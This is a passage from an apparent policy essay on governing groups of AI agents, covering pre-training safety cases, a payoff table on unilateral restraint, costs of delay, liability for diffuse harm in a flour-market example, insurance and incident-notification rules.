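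OpenAI's proposal would also move the check earlier than deployment. This is sensible after the attack on Hugging Face, which involved a model that OpenAI never intended to release. But a safety case written before a training run has to rely on evidence from earlier models, which are an uncertain guide to later ones, so it would have to focus on containment, monitoring and the conditions for stopping the run. The developer would need another safety case before deployment, because the first would provide little evidence about how customers' agents will later behave toward one another.

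Someone also has to judge the argument. If the developer judges its own argument, the precondition is only as strict as the developer wants. An outside reviewer would need access to the evidence and the power to refuse. New York has started a research centre that will evaluate advanced systems independently and help the state review developers' frameworks, according to The Paypers. The centre could become a competent reviewer, but reviewing frameworks does not by itself give it the power to block a release.

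### If one developer waits and another doesn't

Suppose two suppliers sell purchasing agents in the town. Each can release its agents now or spend six months testing them together. If only one releases now, every bakery that wants an agent buys from it, and the resulting shortages cost outsiders 8,000 dollars. If both release now, they split the customers and each causes half the harm. The table shows one supplier's profit in thousands of dollars.

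| This supplier's choice | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 5 |
| Release | 15 | 11 |
| Release and pay for the harm it causes | 7 | 7 |

As long as neither supplier pays for the harm, each earns more by releasing, whatever the other does. If both release, they earn 22,000 dollars between them and outsiders lose 8,000, so the town's net gain is 14,000. If both wait, the net gain is 20,000. A supplier that waits alone gives up 6,000 dollars, and outsiders still lose 8,000. Under these assumptions, critics of unilateral restraint are right that it makes nobody safer.

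The result depends on the bakeries switching to the rival. If half of them kept ordering by phone, fewer agents would be in the market and the shortages might never happen. A developer that says its restraint would be pointless should therefore be able to show how many of its agents a competitor would replace. That number may vary by product, since a small business can probably find another purchasing agent within a day, while a research model that only one company can build may have no substitute for months.

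Making suppliers pay for harm only partly solves the problem. If its rival waits, a supplier now earns 10,000 dollars by waiting and 7,000 by releasing. If its rival has already released, it still earns 7,000 by releasing but only 5,000 by waiting. Once both are waiting, neither gains by releasing, but each needs to believe that the other will wait. A common rule could give them that assurance, and a voluntary accord might too if outsiders could verify that the signatories were keeping it.

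US officials make the same argument about countries. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) quotes White House adviser David Sacks as saying that 50 different state regimes could "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race". A US rule can't stop a foreign developer from training a model abroad, but a country or state can set conditions for agents used within its borders, wherever the developer is based. New York's law already applies to models that operate in the state, even if their developers are headquartered elsewhere. The argument from foreign competition is therefore much weaker against conditions on use than against limits on research.

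### What delay costs

A delay that prevents harm can also prevent benefits, and people rarely notice benefits they never received. The industry has tried to estimate them. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the trade group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about 600 billion dollars through 2035, including some 561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it covers state AI laws as a whole, so we can't use it to work out the cost of testing agents in groups for six months.

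*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, the trade group's chief executive, argued at a debate on 1 December that inconsistent rules are especially expensive for small businesses. This is a reasonable objection to 50 different definitions of an AI product, but a weaker one to New York's safety frameworks, which apply only to developers with more than 500 million dollars in revenue. Requiring groups of agents to be shown safe before deployment could be harder on small firms, because a group can cause harm even if every company in it is small. A shared test environment, paid for by the platform, would spread the cost.

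The loss of defensive uses is the most serious cost of delay. In Anthropic's experiment with open-source software, 45 agents working as a group found 266 security flaws. Suppose a developer holds such a group back for ten weeks of tests, and that attackers have a 1% chance each week of finding any given flaw by themselves. The expected number of flaws they find in the meantime is

$$266 \times (1 - 0.99^{10}) \approx 25$$

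Each of those 25 flaws might harm people who would have been safe if the developer had released the agents sooner. But attackers could use the same agents to find all 266. Concern about how fast attackers might exploit such flaws also led the US administration to consider clearance before release.

Staged access would resolve part of this conflict. The developer could let the software's maintainers use the agents in a controlled environment during the ten weeks, then release them more widely after the repairs. This works only if the maintainers have time to make the repairs and the agents stay contained, so even defensive use needs some safety conditions first. But a rule that banned all use until the developer had finished every test would needlessly delay the repairs.

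### Making the learner pay

**Liability**, the legal duty to compensate for harm, could make a developer that learns from release pay for the harm its system causes in the process. Under a negligence rule, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing, so victims of unforeseen failures may get no compensation. Strict liability suits learning from release better, because the developer pays even if it was careful and could not have discovered the failure sooner.

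When a group of agents causes harm, it is hard to say which of them caused it. Suppose the mills can deliver 120 sacks of flour a week, the bakeries need 100, and the school needs 10 but orders last. After a rumour, each of the bakeries' ten agents orders four extra sacks, so the bakeries' orders rise to 140 and the school gets nothing. If any one agent had ordered normally, the total would still have been 136, so every owner can truthfully say that the school would have gone without flour anyway.

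Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation. Better records can't identify the decisive step, because there isn't one, and investigators can attribute the harm only to the participating agents together. A court could divide the damages in proportion to each bakery's extra orders, so if the school lost 1,000 dollars, each of the ten bakeries might pay 100. Courts have occasionally divided damages by market share when victims couldn't tell which manufacturer's product had hurt them. But calculating the bakeries' shares would require records from all ten. A court could instead let the school claim the full amount from any one bakery, which would then have to recover the others' shares from them. This is easier for the school, but it could ruin a bakery that happened to be easy to find.

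A compensation fund could cover the school's loss without anyone having to prove what caused it. If the school suffers this loss in one week out of 20, the expected cost is 50 dollars a week, and a charge of five dollars per agent would cover it. However, the charge would be the same for cautious and reckless agents. The operator could charge more for agents that place large reserve orders, but it would then need some of the same records as the court.

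Insurers could also make safety a precondition by refusing to cover agents that haven't been tested in groups. This could block unsafe agents even where the law didn't, provided that customers or platforms insisted on insurance. But insurers rely on claims arriving independently. Suppose 1,000 owners each have a 1% chance per year of causing $10,000 of damage. The insurer expects ten claims a year, or $100,000. If the agents are copies that all fail together, the average annual cost is the same, but in one year out of 100 the insurer owes $10 million. It may respond by limiting its cover or excluding such events, and outsiders would again bear the largest losses.

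Current US rules do little to compensate victims. New York's law allows penalties of up to a million dollars for a first violation and three million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of 500 million dollars, the maximum first penalty would be 0.2% of that revenue. According to National Law Review, private parties can't sue under the law, but they keep their other legal claims.

The White House's proposals to Congress could narrow those claims. According to the Los Angeles Times, the White House doesn't want states to penalise developers when third parties use their products unlawfully, or to unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be legal without it. A human baker can legally order four extra sacks of flour. A state that charged agents for reserve orders might therefore violate the second proposal, even though the harm comes from many agents placing legal orders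 at once.

A duty to notify victims would be cheaper and easier to enforce than full liability, and people can't claim compensation for a harm they don't know about. OpenAI took about 30 days after discovering the Medicare intrusion to tell the Australian government. A 72-hour rule would have cut this to three days. New York's rule might not have covered this case, because the law defines critical incidents narrowly and the reports go to the authorities, who may not be the victims.

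The deadline also starts to run only when the developer knows, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. So it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the intrusion, and a developer that looked less carefully would have a later deadline. A stricter rule could require developers to check their agents' records within a fixed time. For harms that no single developer's records reveal, Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations under shared rules report incidents to one another and combine their monitoring data. In the flour market, the platform could then see that agents had emptied the mills and tell the school it had a claim.
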